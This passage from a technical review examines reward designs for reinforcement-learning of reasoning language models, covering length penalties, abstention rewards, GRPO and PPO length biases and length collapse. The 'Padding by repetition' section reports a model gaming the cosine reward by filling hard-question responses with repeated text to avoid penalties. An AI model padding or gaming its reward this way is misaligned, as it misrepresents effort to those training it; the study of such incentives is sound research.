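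Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026), in *HAPO*, compare a response of length L with h, the shortest correct answer that the model has found to the same problem so far in training. Their length score is

f = cos(π/2 × L/h), held at −1 once L reaches 2h

A wrong answer receives the length score f only if f is negative. It therefore loses nothing up to length h, 0.5 points at 1.33h and a full point at 2h or beyond. If the model has never solved the problem, f is zero for every response, which avoids rewarding the shortest failure. A correct answer also receives f but can't lose more than 0.7 points, so it always outscores a wrong one.

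Huang and colleagues exempt short wrong answers from the penalty because these may be attempts at a shorter solution. They present this as a departure from existing methods, though *Kimi k1.5* already had a similar exemption.

Huang and colleagues report that HAPO made responses 33% to 59% shorter than those of the untrained models, while accuracy fell by only 2 to 5 percentage points. The fairer comparison is with the same training without the length score, which also shortened responses and made the models slightly more accurate. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, training on correctness alone gave an average of 66.0% correct with 5,674 tokens, and HAPO gave 62.2% with 3,937 tokens. The length score therefore removed 31% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

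Huang and colleagues also tried giving the length score a tenth of its usual weight. Average length stayed the same, and accuracy fell further, to 59.0%. They suspect GRPO's normalisation is the cause, which is plausible because the weight cancels out in groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, compare each response's length with the group's average, arguing that a fixed standard would penalise hard problems unfairly. They measure length as z, the number of standard deviations above the group's mean. A correct answer earns 1 + 0.3 × tanh(−0.5z). A wrong one earns 0.1 for proper formatting, plus the same length term if that term is negative. The tanh function levels off for extreme values, so a single enormous response doesn't swamp the differences among the rest. A wrong answer of average length keeps its 0.1, one that is a standard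 deviation longer scores about −0.04, and no wrong answer scores below −0.2.

This reward forms the second phase of their training. The first phase rewards correct reasoning traces in which the model's uncertainty about the next token drops often and sharply. On five benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 64.2% accuracy with 7,240 tokens after ordinary GRPO. The length phase on its own gave 62.9% with 5,465 tokens. When the length phase followed the first phase, length fell from 6,625 tokens to 5,450 and accuracy rose from 66.8% to 68.4%. The 68.4% is from the best of four runs, which averaged 66.1%, so the gain in accuracy may be chance, but the reduction in length looks more reliable.

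*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* uses the reward closest to the βℓ term. Zhang and colleagues subtract 0.1 × ℓ for every wrong answer, with ℓ measured relative to a fixed maximum, because they don't want a model to waste tokens on problems it can't solve. A correct answer loses a flat 0.3 only if it exceeds a limit set by the prompt. The user can ask for a short, moderate or long response, which sets the limit at a quarter, a half or the whole of the maximum.

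Both correct and wrong responses became shorter under this reward. Zhang and colleagues think the model learned to stop early on problems that were too hard. But it had no option to abstain, so stopping early usually meant giving a short wrong answer. The researchers also tested a simpler version that subtracts 0.1 × ℓ from the reward for every response, right or wrong. With this version, a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 80.4% on MATH500 with 1,105 tokens, compared with 77.2% and 1,929 tokens after reinforcement learning without the penalty. This is the most encouraging of these results, but the penalty applied to all answers, not only wrong ones.

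### A flat penalty combined with brevity

*GRPO-LEAD* (Zhang and Zuo, 2025) applies the length term only to correct answers. A correct answer earns exp(−0.05z), where z is the number of standard deviations its length is above the mean length of the correct answers in its group. A wrong answer earns −1 whatever its length.

They added the −1 penalty for wrong answers to deter guessing. When a model has limited space and a wrong answer scores 0, a hurried guess is better than running out of room. They observed that average accuracy rose during such training, while the share of questions the model got right in every sample tended to fall. They argue that the penalty, which corresponds to λ = 1, makes the expected reward positive only when the chance of being correct is above 50%.

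This argument has a gap, because the 50% threshold matters only if the model can earn 0 by abstaining, and no response in the design earns 0. A response without an answer presumably counts as incorrect and earns −1. A guess with a 10% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.8, so it is still better than giving no answer.

The penalty did have an effect, however. Zhang and Zuo trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the length reward and extra weight on hard questions, then added the −1 penalty. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 47.0% on AIME 2024 and from 32.5% to 34.5% on AIME 2025. Average length also rose, from 5,323 to 6,104 tokens on AIME 2024 and from 5,437 to 6,308 on AIME 2025. Zhang and Zuo suggest that the model became more careful.

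Another possible explanation for the longer responses is that the penalty weakened the reward for brevity. Moving wrong answers from 0 to −1 roughly doubles the gap between right and wrong, and therefore the standard deviation of rewards in a group that contains both. Because GRPO divides by that standard deviation, the differences between long and short correct answers shrink to about half their previous size.

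The table compares these rewards on one invented group of four rollouts. One is correct and is 1,000 tokens long, making it the shortest correct answer so far. The other three are wrong and have 500, 1,500 and 3,000 tokens. The maximum length is 4,096 tokens. The figures are the points deducted from each wrong answer, excluding the formatting reward and, for *Kimi k1.5*, the unstated weight.

| Reward | 500 tokens | 1,500 tokens | 3,000 tokens | Abstention offered? |
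|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed reward (λ = 0.25, β = 1) | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.98 | Yes |
| *Kimi k1.5* | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | No |
| Huang and colleagues | 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.07 | No |
| Zhang and Zuo | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | No |

Length penalties designed to save tokens can't replace λ, because adding "I don't know" as an option worth 0 would do little under most of these rewards. In *Kimi k1.5*, HAPO and *ERR+*, a short wrong answer loses nothing, so a short guess is never worse than an abstention. Under the reward in *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, abstaining would be the better choice only when the chance of being right is below about 10%, even for an answer of maximum length. Only the flat −1 is large enough to make abstention attractive.

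### Length penalties alongside abstention

No published experiment appears to have trained a model with a reward that penalises wrong answers more as they get longer and gives 0 for abstaining. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, published in October 2026, describes the fixed penalty as the common formulation. Reinforced Hesitation comes closest in form because it deducts more for responses over the length limit, but its penalty increases only once, at that limit.

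*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses models that notice missing information and answer anyway. Its reward combines abstention with a length adjustment that applies only to failures. If a question lacks necessary information, abstaining earns 1 and answering earns 0, with an adjustment of up to 0.1 either way that favours shorter answers. If the question is answerable, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention −1, and the adjustment favours longer wrong answers to encourage fuller reasoning.

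On questions with missing information, the ranking matches that of the proposed reward, with abstention first, then a short unsupported answer, then a long one. But on answerable questions, a wrong answer scores higher than "I don't know", so a model that doesn't know the answer should guess. The reward also requires someone to label each training question as answerable or not.

Gu and colleagues trained two models and compared them with versions that received only the basic scores for answering and abstaining.

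| Model and training | Abstained on questions with missing information | Average length on those questions (tokens) | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, before training | 18.6% | 2,606 | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, basic scores | 52.7% | 1,765 | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, full method | 88.5% | 349 | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, before training | 21.1% | 2,839 | 97.5% |
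| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, basic scores | 63.6% | 1,200 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, full method | 72.4% | 343 | 93.4% |

Models trained with the full method abstained far more often than those trained with the basic scores, and gave about 3 fewer correct answers per hundred answerable questions. But the length term probably explains only a small part of this difference. The full method also used 1,091 worked examples to teach the models to judge whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop at once if it was not. That instruction alone would make abstentions short. The length adjustment is also small compared with the full point that separates abstaining from answering.

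Tsvilodub and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, although their length penalty applies to every response. They trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions, counting an abstention as correct on the unanswerable ones. They trained one version of each model on this score alone. A second version also lost 0.0001 points per token beyond the first 200 (512 for the largest model). A third lost points for the share of its reasoning that came after it first identified missing information.

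All three versions improved abstention in all four models, including the version with no length penalty. The general length penalty cut average reasoning on unanswerable questions from 1,261 tokens to 243, but it also lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 9 percentage points. The more targeted penalty cut reasoning to 591 tokens and lowered accuracy by 3 points. With no length penalty, the models still used 1,170 tokens, and accuracy fell by 2 points.

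## Should a wrong answer cost more when it is long or when it is short?

The proposed reward deducts more points for a long wrong answer than for a short one. Ordinary training tends to penalise short wrong answers more, because of how the standard loss (the quantity that training minimises) averages over tokens. Some developers also do this on purpose, so that a model keeps reasoning about a problem it is likely to get wrong.

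### Standard GRPO is milder on long wrong answers

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage and then divides by the number of tokens. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.01 when the answer has 100 tokens and −0.001 when it has 1,000. The plain policy gradient has no such division, so GRPO in effect divides the whole rollout's advantage by its length. This favours short answers among correct ones and long answers among wrong ones, as Liu, Chen and colleagues point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025).

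Liu and colleagues argue that the division may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, wrote longer responses as training went on. Many people had taken this growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect.

Their correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), divides every rollout by the same constant, such as the maximum response length. It also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. DAPO, another variant, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token equal weight (*λ-GRPO*, 2025).

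The division matters a great deal for the proposed reward. The table below shows how strongly the update discourages each token of a wrong answer, measured as negative advantage per 1,000 tokens. It uses the invented group from the comparison of published rewards, which has one correct answer of 1,000 tokens and three wrong ones of 500, 1,500 and 3,000. For equal weights, the divisor is the group's average length of 1,500 tokens.

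| Reward and averaging | 500 tokens | 1,500 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reward, standard GRPO | 1.15 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Usual reward, equal weight per token | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Proposed reward (λ = 0.25, β = 1), standard GRPO | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Proposed reward, equal weight per token | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

Standard GRPO penalises each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one, and the length penalty only cancels this difference. The longest wrong answer is penalised more per token than the shortest only if all tokens are weighted equally. Raising β is a poor substitute for equal weighting, because at β = 2 the 500-token wrong answer already scores above the group's mean, so training would reinforce it.

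### How large is the effect?

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with the standard GRPO loss and with the Dr. GRPO loss. Responses got longer at first in both runs, but only with standard GRPO did they keep growing after the reward had begun to level off. Wrong answers on five benchmarks were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. Since Dr. GRPO changes two things at once, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the length division.

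*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) measured the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately on Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO, its correct answers grew only slightly longer. Its wrong answers shortened at first and then grew a lot, accounting for most of the overall increase. When the researchers trained the same model only on its own correct answers, wrong answers stayed about as long as correct ones. This suggests that training on wrong answers caused the growth. But leaving them out also reduced accuracy, from 71% with GRPO to 54%.

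Other results suggest a smaller effect. In *R²PO* (2026), an early phase of GRPO lengthened wrong answers to school mathematics problems from 281 tokens to 295 and left correct ones at 212, though these averages come from only 100 problems. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the bias in GRPO not very significant, because the contributions of positive and negative examples roughly balance in each step. It finds a stronger bias in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. However, *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base were much longer than correct ones during training with the standard averaging. The direction of the bias seems clear, but its size evidently depends on the model and the task.

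### A similar tendency in PPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the older method that GRPO simplifies. It trains a second network to predict the final reward from each point in a response and computes a separate advantage for every token. A decay factor d, usually 0.95, controls how much of the final reward earlier tokens receive. At that value, a token 20 places before the end receives about 36% of the reward or penalty, and one 100 places before the end receives 0.6%.

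Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, show that the average loss of a response with T tokens is then approximately

−R / (T × (1 − d))

Here R is the final reward minus the network's last prediction of it. If R is −0.5 and d is 0.95, the loss is 0.01 for a 1,000-token response and 0.001 for a 10,000-token one. They conclude that PPO favours longer responses when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. At d = 1 this preference disappears, but errors in the second network's predictions add up over the response.

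The theorem does not quite prove that responses will get longer, because it compares values of the loss, whereas an update follows the loss's gradient. The mechanism is still plausible. Most of the penalty falls on the last few dozen tokens, including the marker that ends the response, so the model becomes less likely to stop there.

To test the idea, Fatemi and colleagues chose four olympiad problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved and trained it on them with PPO. Every answer received a reward of −0.5, yet the responses grew longer as the loss fell. When they used GRPO on four such problems, responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Every rollout was wrong, so all the advantages were zero and only the KL term was left. Neither reward depended on length, so the choice of algorithm alone can determine whether repeated failure makes a model's responses longer or shorter.

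Fatemi and colleagues also dispute Liu and colleagues' explanation, objecting that a longer response increases both the sum of the token terms and the number that divides it. This is true of the loss as a whole, but the weight on each token still falls, and Liu and colleagues' argument depends on that fall. Both groups agree that a negative advantage encourages longer responses. Liu and colleagues also found the division by response length in all five popular open-source PPO programs they examined, although it is not in the original definition of PPO.

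If failure during training lengthens responses, a model trained on problems it can sometimes solve should give shorter ones. Fatemi and colleagues continued training the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on just eight such mathematics problems. The reward had no length term, but average length on four benchmarks fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119. Average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%, but the whole gain came from multiple-choice science questions, and accuracy on the three mathematics sets fell by 1 to 3 points.

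### An analysis that finds no bias towards length

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, reach a different conclusion about GRPO. Their method uses a second model to find the first mistake in each wrong rollout, but their appendix also analyses ordinary GRPO. They reason that every token except the end marker continues the response. Reinforcing a long rollout therefore encourages length, and discouraging one encourages brevity. Adding up the advantages over all tokens in a group gives a total pressure towards length of

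N × σ × (average length of correct rollouts − average length of wrong rollouts)

where N is the number of rollouts and σ the standard deviation of their rewards. The pressure is positive only if the correct rollouts are longer. GRPO, on this account, amplifies whatever link between length and correctness already exists in the model's responses.

The disagreement comes from how the loss weights tokens. Han and colleagues use DAPO's averaging, which gives every token equal weight, while Liu and colleagues criticise dividing by each response's own length. In the invented group, equal weighting gives a pressure of 4 × 0.433 × (1,000 − 1,667), or about −1,155, so the long wrong answers push the model towards shorter responses. If each rollout is divided by its own length, it contributes only its advantage, and the advantages sum to zero, so the pressure vanishes apart from a tiny term for the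 end markers. Dividing by length therefore removes a pressure that would otherwise shorten responses whenever the wrong ones are longer.

The count is crude because it treats every token as a place where the response might have ended. In Han and colleagues' experiments, responses grew longer under GRPO too. By their formula, this should happen only if correct rollouts were longer than wrong ones for the same questions. Comparisons across different questions don't usually show that pattern.

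### Do long answers cause errors?

Fatemi and colleagues measured the average length of correct and wrong answers for several models:

| Model and benchmark | Correct (tokens) | Wrong (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH500 | 3,518 | 11,519 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 7,462 | 14,269 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 3,204 | 10,436 |
| Phi-4, MATH500 | 529 | 1,107 |
| Phi-4, multiple-choice science | 383 | 406 |

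The gap is large in mathematics and almost absent in Phi-4's answers to science questions. It appears in models with and without long reasoning traces.

Difficulty could produce much of this gap on its own. A model might answer an easy question in 1,000 tokens and get it right 90% of the time, and answer a hard one in 5,000 tokens and get it right 10% of the time. If it tries both equally often, its correct answers will average 1,400 tokens and its wrong ones 4,600, even though length makes no difference to accuracy on either question. The table shows some sign of this effect, since the smaller R1 model's correct answers are more than twice as long on AIME as on the easier MATH500. Length limits widen the gap further, because a response that runs out of space usually counts as wrong.

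The same problem affects measurements over time. As a model improves, more of the questions it still gets wrong are hard ones, so its average wrong answer can get longer even if the way it responds to a given question doesn't change. This could explain part of the growth that Samineni and colleagues observed, but probably not all of it, because the model they trained only on correct answers also improved and its wrong answers did not get longer.

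Difficulty also affects training. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out that a hard training set produces more wrong rollouts, which push the model more strongly towards long responses until it can solve most of the questions. Training on hard questions may therefore create some of the correlation between length and wrong answers that people later cite as evidence that long reasoning goes wrong. A better test would compare correct and wrong responses to the same question.

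### The cosine reward

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) deduct more for short wrong answers than for long ones because they believe a model should think for longer when it is less likely to be right. Among correct answers, they prefer short ones to save computation.

A cosine curve joins the reward at zero length to the reward at the maximum. If ℓ is again the length as a fraction of the maximum, the reward is

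end + ½ × (start − end) × (1 + cos πℓ)

In the main experiments, the score for a correct answer falls from 2 to 1 as its length approaches the maximum, while the score for a wrong answer rises from −10 to 0. A wrong answer loses 5 points at half the maximum length and about 1.5 at three quarters. A response that reaches the limit without finishing loses 10.

Yeo and colleagues wanted to stop responses from growing out of control. They had trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to imitate long reasoning traces, and then trained them with PPO and the usual reward. Responses grew until they hit the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy fell. The length division may have contributed to this growth, since Yeo and colleagues used OpenRLHF, one of the five programs in which Liu and colleagues found it.

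With the cosine reward, Llama's response length and training accuracy became much more stable, and its benchmark scores improved. A version that also penalised repetition raised Llama's MATH500 score from 54.1% to 59.4%. It raised Qwen's from 84.0% to 85.9%, in a setting where training with the usual reward collapsed.

Length can stay under control even though the reward penalises long wrong answers less than short ones, because the 10-point penalty at the limit and the lower reward for long correct answers both discourage longer answers. The experiment introduced all three measures together, so the results support the combination but don't show that short wrong answers should lose more.

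Yeo and colleagues also varied the size of the rewards. Responses became longer when the reward for correct answers was smaller relative to the penalty for wrong ones. They interpret this as learned risk aversion, in which the ratio of reward to penalty determines how confident the model must be before it is better to stop and answer. The answering threshold works the same way, except that there the alternative to answering is saying "I don't know" instead of thinking longer. When they made the reward for correct answers rise with length, from 0 to 10, responses became drastically longer.

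### Padding by repetition

With enough training, the model learned to exploit the cosine reward. On hard questions, it lengthened its reasoning by repeating itself instead of working towards a solution. Yeo and colleagues used the frequency of the word "alternatively" as a rough measure of how often the model tried a new approach, and that frequency fell.

This is unsurprising given the rewards. A model that can't solve a problem loses almost 10 points for a short wrong answer and almost nothing for one that ends just below the length limit, so it can save nearly 10 points by filling the space with any text. Yeo and colleagues observed that the pressure to lengthen answers was strongest when training accuracy was low, and that a stronger repetition penalty was then needed.

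Their remedy deducts 0.05 at each token of any 40-token sequence that repeats an earlier one in the response. Penalising those tokens directly worked better than subtracting a single sum from the reward for the whole response, presumably because the model could then learn which part was at fault. The penalty made responses shorter and improved benchmark results. However, it catches only exact repetition, so a model could in principle still pad its reasoning by rewording the same idea.

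### Phi-4-reasoning

Microsoft used a milder version of this design for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter model. In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report that a correct answer earns 1 up to 25,600 tokens, after which the reward falls along a cosine curve to 0.5 at the maximum of 31,744. The reward for a wrong answer rises from −1 at zero length to −0.5 at 3,702 tokens and stays there for longer answers. A response that never finishes also earns −0.5. A separate penalty, with an eighth of this reward's weight, applies when sequences of five words recur more than five times.

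Abdin and colleagues took a model that already reasoned well and trained it with GRPO for 90 steps on about 6,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 63.1% to 78.0% on AIME 2025 and from 76.6% to 81.9% on Omni-MATH, a larger set of olympiad problems. Responses became about 1.5 times as long on average. The extra length did not improve accuracy on calendar planning, mazes and some other tasks outside mathematics. These comparisons are with the model before reinforcement learning, so they don't isolate the effect of the length term.

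Wrong answers grew faster than correct ones during training, and Abdin and colleagues attribute this to the reward. But their reward for a wrong answer is flat beyond 3,702 tokens, so its length term can't explain growth past that point, and more and more responses were reaching the limit of about 31,000 tokens. The standard division by response length in their loss seems a more likely cause, because it favours making a wrong answer longer, however long it already is. They also suggest that discarding unusually long responses, most of which are wrong, might make training more efficient. That seems to conflict with a reward meant to lengthen wrong answers.

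### When is more thinking worthwhile?

Penalising long wrong answers more heavily makes sense if the extra tokens were wasted, but if more tokens might have led to the right answer, it makes more sense to penalise short ones. Either can be true, depending on the question.

A hypothetical model can answer at a quarter of the maximum length or keep reasoning until three quarters. More reasoning raises its chance of being right from 20% to 50% on one question but leaves it at 10% on another. The table shows the expected rewards. The proposed reward uses λ = 0.25 and β = 1, and the cosine reward uses Yeo and colleagues' main settings.

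| Effect of more reasoning | Proposed: answer early | Proposed: continue | Cosine: answer early | Cosine: continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance rises from 20% to 50% | −0.20 | 0.00 | −6.46 | −0.16 |
| Chance stays at 10% | −0.35 | −0.80 | −7.50 | −1.20 |

The proposed reward encourages more reasoning on the first question and an early answer on the second, while the cosine reward encourages more reasoning on both. Rewarding correct answers already encourages longer reasoning when it helps. The cosine reward also encourages it when it doesn't help, so the padding is a natural result.

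One argument for the cosine design is that a model early in training may not yet be able to use long reasoning traces well, and can learn to do so only if it sometimes writes them. A penalty on long failures could discourage these attempts before they start to succeed. This is a better argument for a temporary length bonus than for a permanent one.

### What would "I don't know" change?

Neither Yeo and colleagues nor Abdin and colleagues gave their models the option to abstain. If abstaining earned 0, each reward would imply a threshold for answering that varies with length. The figures below leave out the repetition penalties and measure length as a fraction of each design's maximum.

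| Length ℓ | Proposed reward (λ = 0.25, β = 1) | Cosine reward | Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 23% | 83% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 82% | 33% |
| 0.50 | 43% | 77% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 56% | 33% |
| 0.95 | 55% | 6% | 46% |

The cosine reward penalises short wrong answers more heavily than the proposed reward does. But near the maximum length, a 6% chance of being right would be enough to make answering worthwhile under the cosine reward. Long nonsense would then score about as well as "I don't know", which the proposed reward is meant to prevent.

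An abstention option might reduce padding. Under the cosine reward, a wrong answer just below the length limit earns almost 0, which is the closest a model can get to abstaining without such an option. If "I don't know" earned the same reward in a few tokens, the model would have no reason to pad a wrong answer.

The same option would weaken the incentive to keep reasoning, though. In the example above, abstaining immediately scores higher than both choices under the cosine reward, even on the question where more reasoning raises the chance of success to 50%. Continuing would score higher only if the chance reached 56%. A model that can't yet predict whether its chance will reach that level may learn to abstain early. Deducting points for early abstentions would counter this, but it would also penalise a model for abstaining quickly when it lacks the fact it needs. A fixed penalty of λ =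 1 sets the threshold at 50% for every length, which avoids the extremes of both designs.

### Choosing the direction for each question

Whether a reward favours short or long wrong answers can also depend on the question. Gu and colleagues' length adjustment favours short ones when the question lacks a necessary fact and long ones when it is answerable. This fits the analysis above, because longer reasoning cannot supply a dog's missing weight but may solve a hard equation.

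The label is a weak point because a question can be answerable in general and still be beyond a particular model. If a model never learned someone's birthday, a longer reasoning trace is unlikely to recover it, yet this reward would favour the longer wrong answer. The adjustment is small, so it encourages padding much less than the cosine reward does, but it is in the wrong direction for cases where the model lacks the knowledge and should say "I don't know".

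The model's results could provide a better guide. If some rollouts for a question are correct, their lengths show whether longer attempts do better. According to Han and colleagues' analysis, GRPO with equal weight per token already moves length towards that of the correct rollouts, without any length term. Questions that every rollout gets wrong are harder to handle, because the usual reward gives no signal and a length term alone would determine whether answers get longer or shorter. The results can't show whether the model needed more tokens or could not have solved the question at any length. One could find out by sampling again with a higher token limit and favouring longer attempts only if some of them succeed, but training would then take considerably more compute.

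## Does penalising long wrong answers damage training?

Accuracy changed by only a few points in most models trained with published penalties for long wrong answers. But a penalty on length can cause length collapse, in which responses become too short for the model to reason and accuracy falls. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, conclude that wrong answers are the main cause. They argue that any penalty, however small, that varies continuously with the length of a wrong answer makes collapse likely. If they are right, the βℓ term is a serious flaw in the proposed reward.

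### Five runs at four penalty weights

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 15,000 mathematics problems for 1,200 steps, using GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem and a limit of 8,192 reasoning tokens. Every run gave correct answers a bonus of up to 0.3 points for brevity (α = 0.3). Wrong answers received a length penalty with a weight β of 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. The researchers ran β = 0 twice with different random seeds. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 and the average number of tokens per response.

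| Step | β = 0, run 1 | β = 0, run 2 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8% / 5,553 | 88.8% / 5,553 | 88.8% / 5,553 | 88.8% / 5,553 | 88.8% / 5,553 |
| 200 | 86.2% / 5,142 | 87.8% / 4,753 | 89.2% / 4,666 | 88.0% / 4,793 | 88.2% / 5,111 |
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
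| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,000 | 87.8% / 2,571 | 55.8% / 984 | 62.4% / 881 | 56.0% / 594 | 67.8% / 1,392 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

All three runs with β above zero collapsed, and so did one of the two at zero. Five runs are too few to establish the sharp boundary that Lee and colleagues see at zero. If β made no difference and four of the five runs collapsed, the one that didn't would still be a β = 0 run 40% of the time. The β = 0 run that collapsed also followed almost the same course as the run at 0.01. The brevity bonus for correct answers, which all five runs shared, may therefore be enough to cause collapse by itself.

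Even the surviving run had deteriorated more than its MATH500 score suggests. By step 1,200, its accuracy had fallen from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench, a harder set of problems, and from 30% to 10% on AIME 2025. GRPO without a length term scored 56.2% on OlympiadBench and 33.3% on AIME 2025.

Across all their rewards, Lee and colleagues report collapse in 8 out of 8 cases where a continuous length term applied to wrong answers. They report collapse in 1 out of 6 cases where the length term applied only to correct answers or used a threshold. A threshold penalty deducts a fixed amount once a response passes a certain length. They say threshold penalties stayed stable, but their list of reward formulas does not include one.

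### Which wrong answers lost points?

The published formula for the β runs gives a wrong answer

−β(1 − ℓ)

where ℓ is again the length as a fraction of the maximum. A very short wrong answer loses the full β, and one of the maximum length loses nothing. This is the direction of the cosine reward. But Lee and colleagues' theory assumes a reward of −βℓ, which charges long errors more. An appendix listing the exact formulas repeats the first version for all three weights, so this is not a slip in a single table. Either the code penalised short errors, or the same sign error appears in both places.

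The order in which the runs collapsed fits the printed formula. A penalty on short errors should slow the fall in length, and the run with the largest β collapsed last. At step 600, average length was 1,598 tokens at β = 0.01, 1,823 at 0.05 and 2,912 at 0.10. With one run at each weight, this order could easily be chance, and Lee and colleagues attribute the timing to fluctuations early in training. Still, a penalty on long errors should produce the opposite order.

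If the printed formula is right, the reward in the β runs slightly favours long errors, so the runs don't test a penalty on them. They do show that a model can collapse even under such a reward, presumably because of the brevity bonus. If the formula is a misprint, the runs do penalise long errors, but there are too few runs to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the bonus.

Two of the other rewards provide some further evidence. One deducts 0.3ℓ from every response, so it penalises long correct answers as much as long wrong ones. Training with it collapsed to 68.0% accuracy and 561 tokens. The other, a version of GRPO-LEAD, gives every wrong answer −1 whatever its length. Training with this reward also collapsed, to 55.8% and 1,005 tokens. According to the theory it should not have, because a flat penalty doesn't favour one length of wrong answer over another. In the original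 GRPO-LEAD study, adding the flat −1 made responses longer, but the reward there distinguished much less sharply between long and short correct answers.

All of these runs also had a less obvious length penalty. Lee and colleagues added one point for a response with properly marked reasoning and a boxed final answer. A response that reaches the length limit before its boxed answer misses that point, so an unfinished wrong answer scores one point less than a finished one. This difference is 100 times the largest that β = 0.01 can make, and it applied even at β = 0.

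Responses can collapse even without a length penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model trained with ordinary GRPO to answer questions about sound gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its responses shrank almost to nothing. Rewarding good reasoning steps made responses grow without limit until the researchers added a length penalty, which made training more stable in that setting.

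### Can advantages grow without limit?

Lee and colleagues attribute collapse to the way GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group. When a group has both correct and wrong answers, the reward gap between them accounts for most of the standard deviation, so the length term exerts only a small, steady pressure. When every answer is wrong, the standard deviation depends on length alone. They argue that as the lengths become more alike, the standard deviation approaches zero, so the advantages grow without bound and push the model sharply towards empty responses.

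Normalisation doesn't make the advantages grow when wrong answers have similar lengths. Suppose four wrong answers have 1,000, 1,010, 1,020 and 1,030 tokens, and each loses points in proportion to its length. The mean is 1,015 tokens and the standard deviation is about 11.2, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, however small β is. The earlier group of four wrong answers had the same advantages, although their lengths ranged from 10% to 70% of the maximum. Normalisation therefore makes a trivial difference in length count as much as a large one.

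No advantage in a group of size G can exceed √(G − 1). The advantages add up to zero, and their squares add up to G. If one rollout has advantage A, the other advantages add up to −A, so their squares total at least A²/(G − 1). So A² + A²/(G − 1) cannot exceed G, which gives the limit. For the 16 rollouts in these experiments, the limit is about 3.87.

Lee and colleagues' own proposition gives an advantage of 1 for a group of two, which equals this limit. Their proof gets an infinite advantage by letting the standard deviation of the lengths shrink while the difference between them stays fixed. This can't happen with two responses, because the standard deviation is always half the difference.

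Many GRPO programs also add a small constant, such as 0.0001, to the standard deviation. With β at 0.01 and a maximum of 8,192 tokens, that constant would reduce the largest advantage in the example from 1.34 to about 0.16.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the effect more accurately, as magnifying very small differences to values of order one. This can still harm training if the differences are mostly noise. In that study, removing the division improved results when rewards were noisy and continuous, but made little difference when rewards only marked answers right or wrong.

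*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommendation system in which the reward for an item was the share of people who had named it. A recommendation that matched one person out of 40 could receive the same advantage as one that matched all 40. One model trained this way became unstable after about 850 steps, and its KL divergence from the reference copy rose from 0.6 to 47. Another model trained normally once the researchers controlled response length, so they treat the instability as a worst case.

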